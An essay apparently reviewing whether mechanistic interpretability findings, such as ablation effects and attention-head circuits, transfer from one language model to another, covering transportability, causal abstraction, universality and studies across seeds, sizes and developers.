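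The formal theory of these problems is called transportability, and the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed it. A researcher draws a diagram of the causes at work and marks each variable whose distribution or mechanism might differ between source and target. The theory then determines whether she can compute the target effect by combining experiments on the source with observations of the target. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in their mix of input types z, and the formula is:

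target effect = Σ_z (source effect within z × target share of z)

Suppose that ablating a head lowers a model's accuracy by 60 points on one type of prompt and by 10 on another. The researcher's test set contains equal numbers of each, so the mean drop is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 points. Users send the first type only 10% of the time, so the mean drop on their prompts is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 points. Applying the published figure of 35 to deployment would overstate the head's importance by more than a factor of two, even though the head is the same.

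The calculation requires the target shares, which normally means access to records of what users send, and test results for every type of prompt they send. Suppose 5% of their prompts belong to a third type that nobody tested, and the second type falls to 85%. The two known types then contribute 6 + 8.5 = 14.5 points to the mean loss in accuracy. Ablation could lower or raise accuracy on the untested prompts by up to 100 points, so the mean loss is between 9.5 and 19.5 points.

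The effect within each type of prompt must also stay the same, and this requirement is the easiest to miss. If the weights are identical, the effect on any individual prompt stays the same, because the network performs the same computation on it wherever it came from. But the average effect for a broad type may change if the mix of prompts within it changes. For example, an effect of 60 points might be the average of 90 on short prompts and 30 on long ones. If users send only long prompts of that type, the true mean effect is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 points, not 15. Dividing the prompts more finely can fix this, but researchers may not know which division matters.

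Van Eersel and colleagues recommend a statistical method that could help with this. It sorts cases by how the effect behaves, so researchers don't have to choose the groups beforehand. In their example, 210 children aged 5 to 12 had to remember the order of pictures, some of which looked alike and some of which had names that sounded alike. When researchers grouped the children by age, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of picture. The method found five groups that differed in whether they relied on verbal or visual memory, and age had little to do with which group a child was in. An interpretability researcher could similarly group prompts by the measured effect of an ablation, then look for features that identify each group among users' prompts.

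This does not make the formula valid for a model with new weights, because the drops of 60 and 10 points depend on the source's weights. Suppose that M has a head that plays a similar role, but that ablating it lowers performance by 5 points on the first type and 40 on the second. With the 10/90 mix, the true mean drop is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.5 points, but the formula still gives 15. The researcher could not detect this error from the calculation. She would have to ablate the head in M, which is what she was trying to avoid.

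Khosrowi describes a classroom example of the same failure. Extra lessons help pupils in one place review what they learned, but in another place classmates stigmatise the pupils who need the lessons, and those pupils' results fall. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take the lessons would then push the prediction in the wrong direction.

The formula could apply across models if z stood for types of model instead of types of prompt. But a single target model M belongs to only one type, so that type has a weight of 1 and the formula reduces to M's effect being equal to the effect in source models of the same type. We can rely on this equality only if the definition of the type includes whatever determines the effect, and deciding whether it does requires a causal account of how training produces circuits.

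### Identical weights

If two computers hold the same weights and perform the same arithmetic on the same input, every activation and the result of every ablation will be the same. A circuit finding about one copy of a downloaded model therefore holds for every other copy on the same prompts, with no need to argue that the copies are similar. This avoids the extrapolator's circle, because anyone can confirm that two files match by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) without knowing anything about the circuit.

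Outsiders cannot make this check on a closed model. The company could replace the weights without changing the product's name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that restrictions on information about how companies build and deploy models threaten the inferences researchers draw from those models.

Quantisation, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, also produces a model that is not identical to the original. It rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible codes, while a 4-bit format has only 16. The architecture stays the same, but the weights are now approximations. A finding about the original then transfers only if the rounding errors are too small to affect that finding.

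A researcher can check this for some claims with simple arithmetic. Suppose that quantising GPT-2 small changed every logit by at most 0.2. The difference between Mary's logit and John's could then change by at most 0.4, so the model would keep its answer on a sentence with the average difference of 3.56, but might not on one with a difference of 0.3. A claim about a head compares a normal run with an ablated one. If the same limit held in both runs, the measured effect of the ablation could change by up to 0.8, which could eliminate an effect of 0.5 but not one of 3. It would be safer to repeat a few important ablations on the quantised model, which is easy because the researcher already knows what to ablate.

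Even with identical weights, different software or chips can give slightly different activations, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. These differences are normally tiny in a neural network, but they can change the next token when two candidates have almost equal scores, and the model then continues from a different text. Averages over many prompts should hardly change, but a claim about a long response to one prompt is less secure.

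### What exactly is the claim?

If the original finding was vague, it is hard to say what has to match in the target model. Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in how often a model refuses requests when someone overwrites the activations at a given layer. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They compare explanations in the same equivalence class to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Two proposed circuits may likewise fit every experiment so far but predict different results for the next one.

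Their main example is refusal, a chatbot's declining of harmful requests. They use Pearl's division of causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals:

| Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only refusal mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals |
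| On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in that run | Whether it would do so on other inputs |

Even the best evidence in this table does not show that a finding holds on new prompts in the same model, so a claim about another model needs still more support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. For example, readers may take "encodes" to imply a causal role when the experiment showed only a correlation.

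Joshi and colleagues' claim that counterfactuals remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision is open to question, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether it refuses. They reply in effect that overwriting an activation also changes how the rest of the network processes it, so the result may depend on how the researcher made the change. This is a good reason to specify the intervention, but once she has done so, the experiment gives the answer for that prompt.

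Pragmatic interpretability, which Neel Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025, poses a different challenge. They recommend choosing proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards the real goal. By this standard, a method that reliably detects harmful requests has succeeded, whether or not it has found the model's real refusal mechanism. Part of their case concerns sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often scored these tools on how accurately they reconstructed the activations, but accurate reconstruction is little evidence about what the model had learned.

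Joshi and colleagues accept that criticism but answer that a method's success on a proxy is informative only if whatever made it work is also present outside the proxy. They cite classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and argue that the training data had not determined which features should generalise. This reply is fair when nobody can test the target, but the pragmatic approach is often enough when somebody can. They allow that extensive robustness testing partly addresses reliability in deployment, and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework by using it to predict failures.

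How much a researcher needs to establish also depends on how she will use the finding. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying a group of directions in the activations that together represent refusal may be enough to steer a model towards it. Editing a single piece of knowledge, however, requires separating the individual elements.

The finding about head 9.9 illustrates what their standard would require. The estimand is the average fall in the logit difference, over sentences from the 15 templates, when a researcher replaces the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on sentences with three unrelated names. The intervention class is path patching with replacements of that kind. The equivalence class contains every account of the head that predicts the same fall. These definitions are precise for GPT-2 small, but they don't identify a component of M. Before asking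 whether the estimand has a similar value in M, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which part of M, if any, corresponds to head 9.9.

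## When do two models have the same circuit?

Head 9.9 in one model need not correspond to head 9.9 in another, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in 12! orders, about 479 million, without changing what the layer computes. If a second training run also put a single name mover in layer 9, the chance that it was head 9 would be one in twelve. The neurons inside an MLP can be reordered in the same way.

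Layer numbers are more informative than head numbers because layers run in sequence, and a head can use only what earlier layers have written. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that a layer's place is not arbitrary, whereas head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is. But layer 9 is near the end of a 12-layer model and before the middle of a 24-layer one, so anyone comparing the two models has to choose whether to match layers by number or by relative depth.

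### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since every brain is different. They match cells across animals by properties such as gene expression, connections and patterns of activity over time. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond. Applied to the induction circuit, they give five different claims:

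| Axis | What researchers compare | Claim about two models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Both have heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it |
| Developmental | When the components appear in training | In both, these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where the components are | In both, these heads are about halfway through the layers |
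| Relational | How the components connect | In both, these heads use the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | In both, these heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

The token count and depth are examples from Trott's template claims. He thinks induction heads do well on four of the axes. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, where they appear at similar relative depths and develop similarly during training, and they are defined partly by their link to a previous-token head. He knows of no study of the configurational axis.

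Before asking whether two heads' weights are in the same region, researchers would also have to remove differences that don't affect what the heads do. A head in a model like GPT-2 computes which tokens to attend to using the product of two sets of weights. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so two heads can do exactly the same thing with very different weights.

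Comparing circuits on the developmental axis depends on when a circuit counts as having formed. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (2025) tracked circuits that represent who did what to whom in a sentence, and found that their structure settled before the model came to depend on them. Dating such a circuit by its structure would therefore give an earlier time than dating it by the first checkpoint at which ablating it does damage. The circuits also transferred only partly between model sizes and architectures. In Trott's own experiment, on heads that attend to the previous token, the timing of the heads' emergence was more consistent across models than their position.

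### Is function enough?

Trott considers the objection that the functional axis is enough. He accepts that it is probably the only axis strictly needed to say that two circuits implement the same function, and compares this to evolution, where different organisms often reach the same result by different means. But the other axes add information. For example, if circuits with the same function appear earlier in larger models, that is worth explaining. Agreement on several axes also makes it more plausible that two circuits are really alike.

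This leaves open what counts as a function. Trott's example is that knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. That is a loose standard, because networks with identical behaviour can differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers used activation patching to find the smallest set of units in each network that carried the running answer. A set passed if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output to match that input more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may all use one algorithm and spread it over different numbers of units, but we can't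 tell from their accuracy whether they do.

Attention patterns do not reliably indicate a head's function either. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected heads by their attention patterns and ablated them in 12 combinations of task and model. Some heads with the expected pattern correlated with the task but did not contribute to it, and others interfered with it.

The induction circuit is a difficult case for the view that two models have the same circuit if their circuits serve the same function. In the usual version, a previous-token head marks "Kowalski" as the token that came after "Marta", and the induction head attends to the token with that mark. Another model could find the earlier "Marta" and record its position, and a later head could then attend to the next position. Both models would complete the name. By a broad functional standard they have the same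 circuit, but the second has no head that does the previous-token head's job. If an induction circuit must include a link to a previous-token head, as Trott says, then function alone is not enough to show that a model has one.

### Signatures written in logic

*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes a formal description of each circuit, made up of two signatures, so that researchers can compare findings from different models. The causal functional signature records what the circuit's components do, based on estimates of how much each one contributes to the output and on the roles of the tokens involved. The architectural signature describes how the circuit is built, in terms that do not depend on the size of the model.

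The architectural signature comes from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program receives facts about examples and searches for a rule that covers the examples of one class and excludes the rest. A rule for induction circuits might look like this:

*A circuit belongs to the class if it contains a head A and a head B, A attends to the preceding token, B is in a later layer than A, and B uses A's output.*

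A and B are variables that can stand for any head. The rule might fit with head 2.3 as A and head 5.7 as B in a small model, and with heads 4.11 and 13.2 in a larger one. Because the rule contains no head or layer numbers, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary part of a head's address.

Aljaafari and colleagues compare two signatures using θ-subsumption, a relation from logic. One rule θ-subsumes another if some substitution for its variables (the θ) turns each of its conditions into a condition of the other rule. Suppose that a second rule repeats the one above and also requires B to copy the token it attends to. The first rule θ-subsumes the second, but the second does not θ-subsume the first, because the first has no condition about copying. The relation can therefore show that one finding is a special case of another, which a similarity score between 0 and 1 cannot. Two rules that θ-subsume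 each other are equivalent.

The functional signatures distinguished between tasks that models solve by copying through attention and tasks in which MLPs bind pieces of information together. The architectural signatures told circuits apart substantially better than two standard methods, one that scores the similarity of two graphs and one that summarises each circuit as a list of numbers. Aljaafari and colleagues also report that the signatures support transfer across model sizes and families.

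These results show that the signatures distinguish circuits well. It is harder to show that two circuits with equal signatures perform the same computation, because a rule can include only the properties that its designers chose. If their vocabulary had no term for attending to the preceding token, the two versions of the induction circuit above might receive the same signature. Researchers also need to find a circuit in the second model before they can check whether the rule fits it, so signatures do not avoid the extrapolator's circle. And a rule learned from examples summarizes replications but does not explain why training would produce such a circuit in a model outside the sample.

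### Testing for a shared algorithm

Researchers can use causal abstraction to compare models without matching their components. They propose an algorithm with named intermediate steps and specify which activations in a network represent each step. If the network runs the algorithm, changing a step in the algorithm should have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations.

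Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small case. The input is four binary digits. The answer is yes if both pairs of digits match or if neither does, and no if only one pair matches. The algorithm computes B1, whether the first two digits match, and B2, whether the last two match, and answers yes if B1 and B2 are the same. In the network, two hidden units represent the first pair. One holds the first digit minus the second and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative values set to zero. The two units are equal exactly when the digits match, so the map reads B1 as true when they are equal. One test goes as follows:

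1. Run both on 1, 1, 0, 1. B1 is true and B2 is false, so the answer is no.
2. Run both on a second input, 1, 0, 0, 0, in which B1 is false.
3. Rerun the algorithm on the first input, but with B1 taken from the second. Both steps are now false, so it answers yes.
4. Rerun the network on the first input, but with the two hidden units taken from the second. The network also answers yes, as the algorithm predicted.

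An interchange intervention is activation patching in which a proposed algorithm predicts the answer the network will give after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives that answer. Two networks count as running the same algorithm if both score close to 100%, even if the algorithm's variables map to entirely different components in each network.

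Whether two models have the same circuit then depends heavily on which maps a researcher may use. Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers faced this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics argued that this condition was trivially easy to meet, and convinced many that stricter criteria were needed.

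The digit task shows how a map can change the description of a mechanism. A circuit could compute B1, separately compute the final answer from all four digits, and pass that answer to the output. Since B2 is true exactly when B1 and the answer agree, a reversible map turns this circuit into the algorithm with two comparisons. The circuit then appears to be still working out the answer in its middle layer, when it already has the answer there. Under this map, some simple changes to the algorithm correspond to complicated changes in the circuit.

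### Several algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation of certain kinds.

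They first searched for circuits and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found 25 distinct readings that fitted the activations exactly. They then took two candidate algorithms and tested whether the network implemented them. One checks for "A and not B" and for "B and not A", and returns true if either holds. The other checks for "A or B" and for "not both", and returns true if both hold. The network passed the interchange tests perfectly for both algorithms, under 159 different mappings in all.

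This undermines comparisons between models. Two researchers could analyse identical copies of this network, report different algorithms with perfect scores, and conclude that the copies work differently. Agreement is also weaker evidence that two networks work the same way, since networks that work differently could both pass the test for whichever algorithm a researcher tried.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so experimenters have little evidence to distinguish one explanation from another. A richer task would probably rule some explanations out. But a large network also has far more subsets of components, too many to check, so researchers studying a language model do not know how many rival explanations still fit their results.

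Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatist could ask only that it predict the network's behaviour or help to control it. This standard is reasonable for the network being studied, where all the explanations with perfect scores agree about the tests so far, but it helps less with transfer. If a second network runs only one of the two XOR algorithms, the competing explanations lead to different predictions about it, and the data from the first network give no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter criteria, and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

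### Maps that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that the map can be as complicated as one likes. The theorem needs four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer loses information, so that different inputs always produce different activations.
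- Every possible answer can result from some setting of the activations in each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

The proof uses the fact that if a layer's activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated function can calculate any intermediate step from them. If some setting of the layer also produces each answer, the function can translate a change in that step into activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network can therefore pass the test because of computation done by the function.

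The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on identifying indirect objects. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the name that completes the pattern. With a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models whose weights were still random. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task even when fully trained. The scores come from held-out examples, so the map had not simply memorised its training cases.

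The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. A map built from an eight-layer network scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including those before that step. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance did.

Flexible maps did not always work in practice. Sutter and colleagues also tried three algorithms on a version of the digit task that used short lists of numbers instead of digits. One algorithm copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Further tests suggested that their map was too small, because the network retained the information. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited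 data.

The unrestricted test is nearly useless for comparing two models, because it would find the same algorithm in a trained model and in an untrained copy. Restricting researchers to linear maps makes the test able to distinguish them again. But this restriction assumes that networks represent information along straight directions in their activations, and there is good evidence that some concepts are exceptions. A model that used the right algorithm but stored a step in a curved form would fail the linear test. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers can still use the same class of map for both models and run the test on an untrained network as a control. If the untrained network also passes, the result is not evidence that the two models have an algorithm in common.

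### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to establish that two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They reason that changing components outside a model's circuit should not change its algorithm, so the resulting variants all use the same one. If models X and Y share an algorithm, then X should resemble Y about as closely as it resembles its own variants. They measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation can map one model's activations to the other's.

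Their congruity score is 1 when X's variants and Y are equally close to X on average, and likewise with the models reversed. It is 0 when each model is always closer to its own variants than to the other model. To check the method, they hand-coded six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms.

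Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on an indirect-object task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. They conclude that, on this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would be enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

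The hand-coded test is strong evidence because the true algorithms were known. The result on language models is harder to interpret because models in the same family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva cannot explain why two of the Pythia models were unusually close to particular GPT-2 models. They also needed to know each model's circuit to keep it intact when making variants, so the method still requires the circuit analysis it is meant to avoid.

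### The level at which mechanisms stay constant

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers may be comparing the wrong things when they look for sameness. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. They see a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same model may learn different individual features, even though each full set of features covers the same part of the activation space.

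They advise treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. A researcher who starts with heads should check whether the explanation holds across seeds, sizes or tasks, and should move to a more abstract description if it does not. This is sensible, and it explains why head numbers don't transfer while still allowing for general findings. But the difficulties with causal abstraction arise at the level of algorithms, so moving up to that level does not avoid them. Someone who says that two models share an algorithm still has to say which maps were allowed and which rival algorithms the experiments ruled out.

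Researchers also risk describing the circuits more and more abstractly until the models agree. Every model that completes the indirect-object sentences correctly "outputs the name that occurs once", but that describes the models' shared behaviour rather than a shared mechanism. A researcher who chooses the level of description after seeing the results can always find one at which the finding generalises. The finding would be more convincing if the researcher chose the level first and said what result in the second model would count against the claim.

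More abstract claims also support fewer predictions about a model's internals. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared which type of attention head mattered most for identifying indirect objects in several models. It was the name movers in GPT-2 small, previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, and the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, a larger relative of OLMo, it was again the name movers. These models may all follow the same algorithm and differ only in which step has backups, but knowing that algorithm would not be enough to predict which ablation does the most damage. The paper concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over to new models, but that researchers should work out the circuit itself afresh each time.

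Both versions of the induction circuit find the earlier "Marta" and copy what came next, so both produce "Kowalski". Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from repeating private names, and has read that ablating the previous-token heads worked in another model. If her model uses the version that relies on positions, the ablation will leave the copying intact, even though the published claim about the algorithm is true of her model.

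## Do separately trained models develop the same circuits?

The developer who wants to stop her model from repeating private names needs to know how often separately trained models develop the same version of a circuit. Researchers have compared models that differ only in their random seed, models of different sizes, and models from different companies with different architectures.

### The universality hypothesis

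In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay about networks that classify images, Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or group of neurons responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle. They had found curve detectors in four image networks with different architectures, along with neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such simple visual features were typical.

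If the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new network. In the opposite case, researchers could only study a few important models individually. They compared this to a biology in which every species had its own kinds of organelles, so that studying cells in general would make little sense. In an intermediate case, only some lessons would carry over between models.

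They also set a standard of proof that few later studies have met. The standard requires researchers to show first that the same feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many models. A neuron that detects fur in one network may correlate strongly with a neuron that detects dogs' bodies in another, because fur and dogs' bodies usually appear in the same photographs. Researchers must then find matching features in several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

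Researchers have since used "universality" for several kinds of similarity, and two models can share one kind without sharing the others. Their representations are similar if their activations group inputs in the same way, for instance by placing questions about chemistry close together. Their components are similar if each model has a head or neuron with the same pattern of activity. Those components have similar causal effects if disabling or patching them changes both models' outputs in the same way. Only similar causal effects show that both models use the component to produce the behaviour.

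### Models that differ only in their seed

Trott tested two of his axes of correspondence, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, so he had 36 models trained on the same text. At each of 16 checkpoints, he ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and calculated a score for every head h on every sentence:

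R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention from token i to the token before it. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1. Trott tracked the highest score in each model through training.

At every size, the score rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had read about 2 billion tokens. The trajectories had a mean correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they may seem, because any two curves that start flat, rise at about the same point and then stay high will correlate strongly, even if one ends up twice as high as the other. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, but none falls between steps 512 and 1,000,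 so Trott could not distinguish a head that formed at step 600 from one that formed at step 900.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers. The results for position, unlike those for timing, also changed when Trott measured attention differently.

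Trott did not ablate any heads, and he acknowledges that an attention pattern alone does not establish how a head affects the model's predictions. His study is therefore good evidence that similar components appear at similar times, but not that they have similar causal effects.

Individual neurons recur less reliably. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues (2024) that only a small share of neurons recurred across GPT-2 training runs. The rest of the computation could still be the same, because two networks can spread the same information over their neurons differently.

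*Same behavior, different mechanism* provides a causal test across seeds, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that a Stanford project had trained from different seeds. The researchers ran each model on pairs of indirect-object sentences that differed only in which name was repeated, and therefore in the right answer. They then replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token with those from the other sentence. As with the recurrent networks, they looked for the smallest set of components, here heads, whose replacement made the model prefer the other sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. They tried every head individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads.

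| Model | Smallest sufficient set (layer.head) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |

In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair of heads was enough. The head numbers show no pattern, as expected, but every pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. This is strong evidence that heads with the same causal effect form at nearly the same depth regardless of the training seed. The evidence covers only part of the circuit, because swapping outputs at the last token doesn't test the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold, and at 95%, two of the five models need three.

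OpenAI's model is the exception, although it has almost the same architecture. The best pair among its most influential heads succeeded only 47% of the time. Its three heads are in layers 7 and 8, and all belong to the group of four that Wang and colleagues found to direct attention away from the repeated name. The five Stanford models share a training recipe that OpenAI did not use, so the recipe may matter more here than the seed. This is a guess, because only one model comes from outside the Stanford group. But if it is right, the five agreements count as little more than one piece of evidence about models from other developers.

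Small networks trained on mathematics show how models can share a method and still differ in the details. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. Hours on a clock form a group, in which 7 hours plus 8 hours gives 3 o'clock. One way to calculate this is by rotation:

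1. Turn a hand by 30° for each hour. Seven hours is 210° and eight is 240°.
2. Add the angles. The total, 450°, leaves the hand in the same place as 90°.
3. Find the hour at that angle. Three hours is 3 × 30° = 90°, so the answer is 3.

Turning the hand by 150° for each hour also works. Seven hours is 1,050° and eight is 1,200°. The total, 2,250°, again leaves the hand at 90°, the same position as three hours (450°). Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, describes the versions of this method available for any finite group.

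Chughtai and colleagues examined the networks' weights and outputs, checked their account with ablations, and found that the networks consistently learned this kind of algorithm. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learn for the task, but which of these circuits a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called the evidence for universality mixed. In the clock example, a claim that networks add hours by rotation would transfer to a new network, but a claim that they use 30° might not. Removing the 30° rotation would have no effect on a network that used only 150°. General claims are also unusually easy to make about this task because the mathematics gives a complete list of the possible versions of the algorithm, while nobody has such a list for identifying indirect objects.

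### Models of different sizes

In Trott's experiment, larger models formed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and the heads' scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. Trajectories were also more similar between two large models than between two small ones. Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models and also found similar timing across sizes.

Causal tests give a less orderly picture. *Same behavior, different mechanism* applied its swapping method to models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using prompts that ask for a country's capital. The smallest sufficient set had three heads in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, two in the 1.5-billion model and three in the 3-billion model, although all three models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly. Interpolating between the smallest and largest models would therefore have given the wrong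 number for the middle one.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5 by ablating heads in order of how much damage each one did. The table shows how many ablations it took to cause 80% damage on each task. The factual-recall figures use facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
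|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

One entry is doubtful, because Venkatesh reports in the text that factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B took eight ablations, not one. Still, the two families clearly differ more from each other than models of different sizes differ within either family.

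The position of the most damaging head for indirect objects did not carry over from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the two larger ones. It was in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model and in the first layer of the others. In Pythia it shifted less, from about two-thirds of the way through the smallest model to about halfway through the others.

A bottleneck in the first layer may be necessary for almost any task, rather than part of a name-tracking circuit. Every later layer depends on what the first one writes, and disabling all the first layer's heads also cut factual recall by more than 90% in the two larger Qwen2.5 models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from whole components can include parts that many tasks need. These circuits overlapped even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and a benchmark of science questions, while circuits made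 of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. So even when two models need the same component for a task, that is weak evidence of a shared algorithm unless researchers also show that other tasks do not need it.

A more basic problem with the indirect-object results is that the right name had only a small advantage over the wrong one in Venkatesh's models on these prompts. The logit difference was 0.29 to 0.55 in the Pythia models and 0.39 to 1.37 in Qwen2.5, compared with 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small. A difference of 0.29 makes the right name only 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one. When the advantage is this small, disabling almost any important head may remove it.

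The two studies also appear to disagree about Qwen2.5 1.5B. Venkatesh reversed the model's preference on indirect objects by ablating just one head. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, no single head or pair could reliably switch the model's answer, and the smallest sufficient set had three to five heads. Both results can be right, because the model may need a head that cannot determine the answer alone. Anyone comparing circuit sizes in two models should run the same experiment on both.

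### Different developers and architectures

The most convincing replication across developers is of a circuit related to induction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this circuit in Qwen2.5 models processing sequences whose continuation depends on a hidden context. Some attention heads represent which context applies, and the induction heads depend on those heads. The researchers then repeated some of their experiments on Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B and Alibaba's newer Qwen3 0.6B.

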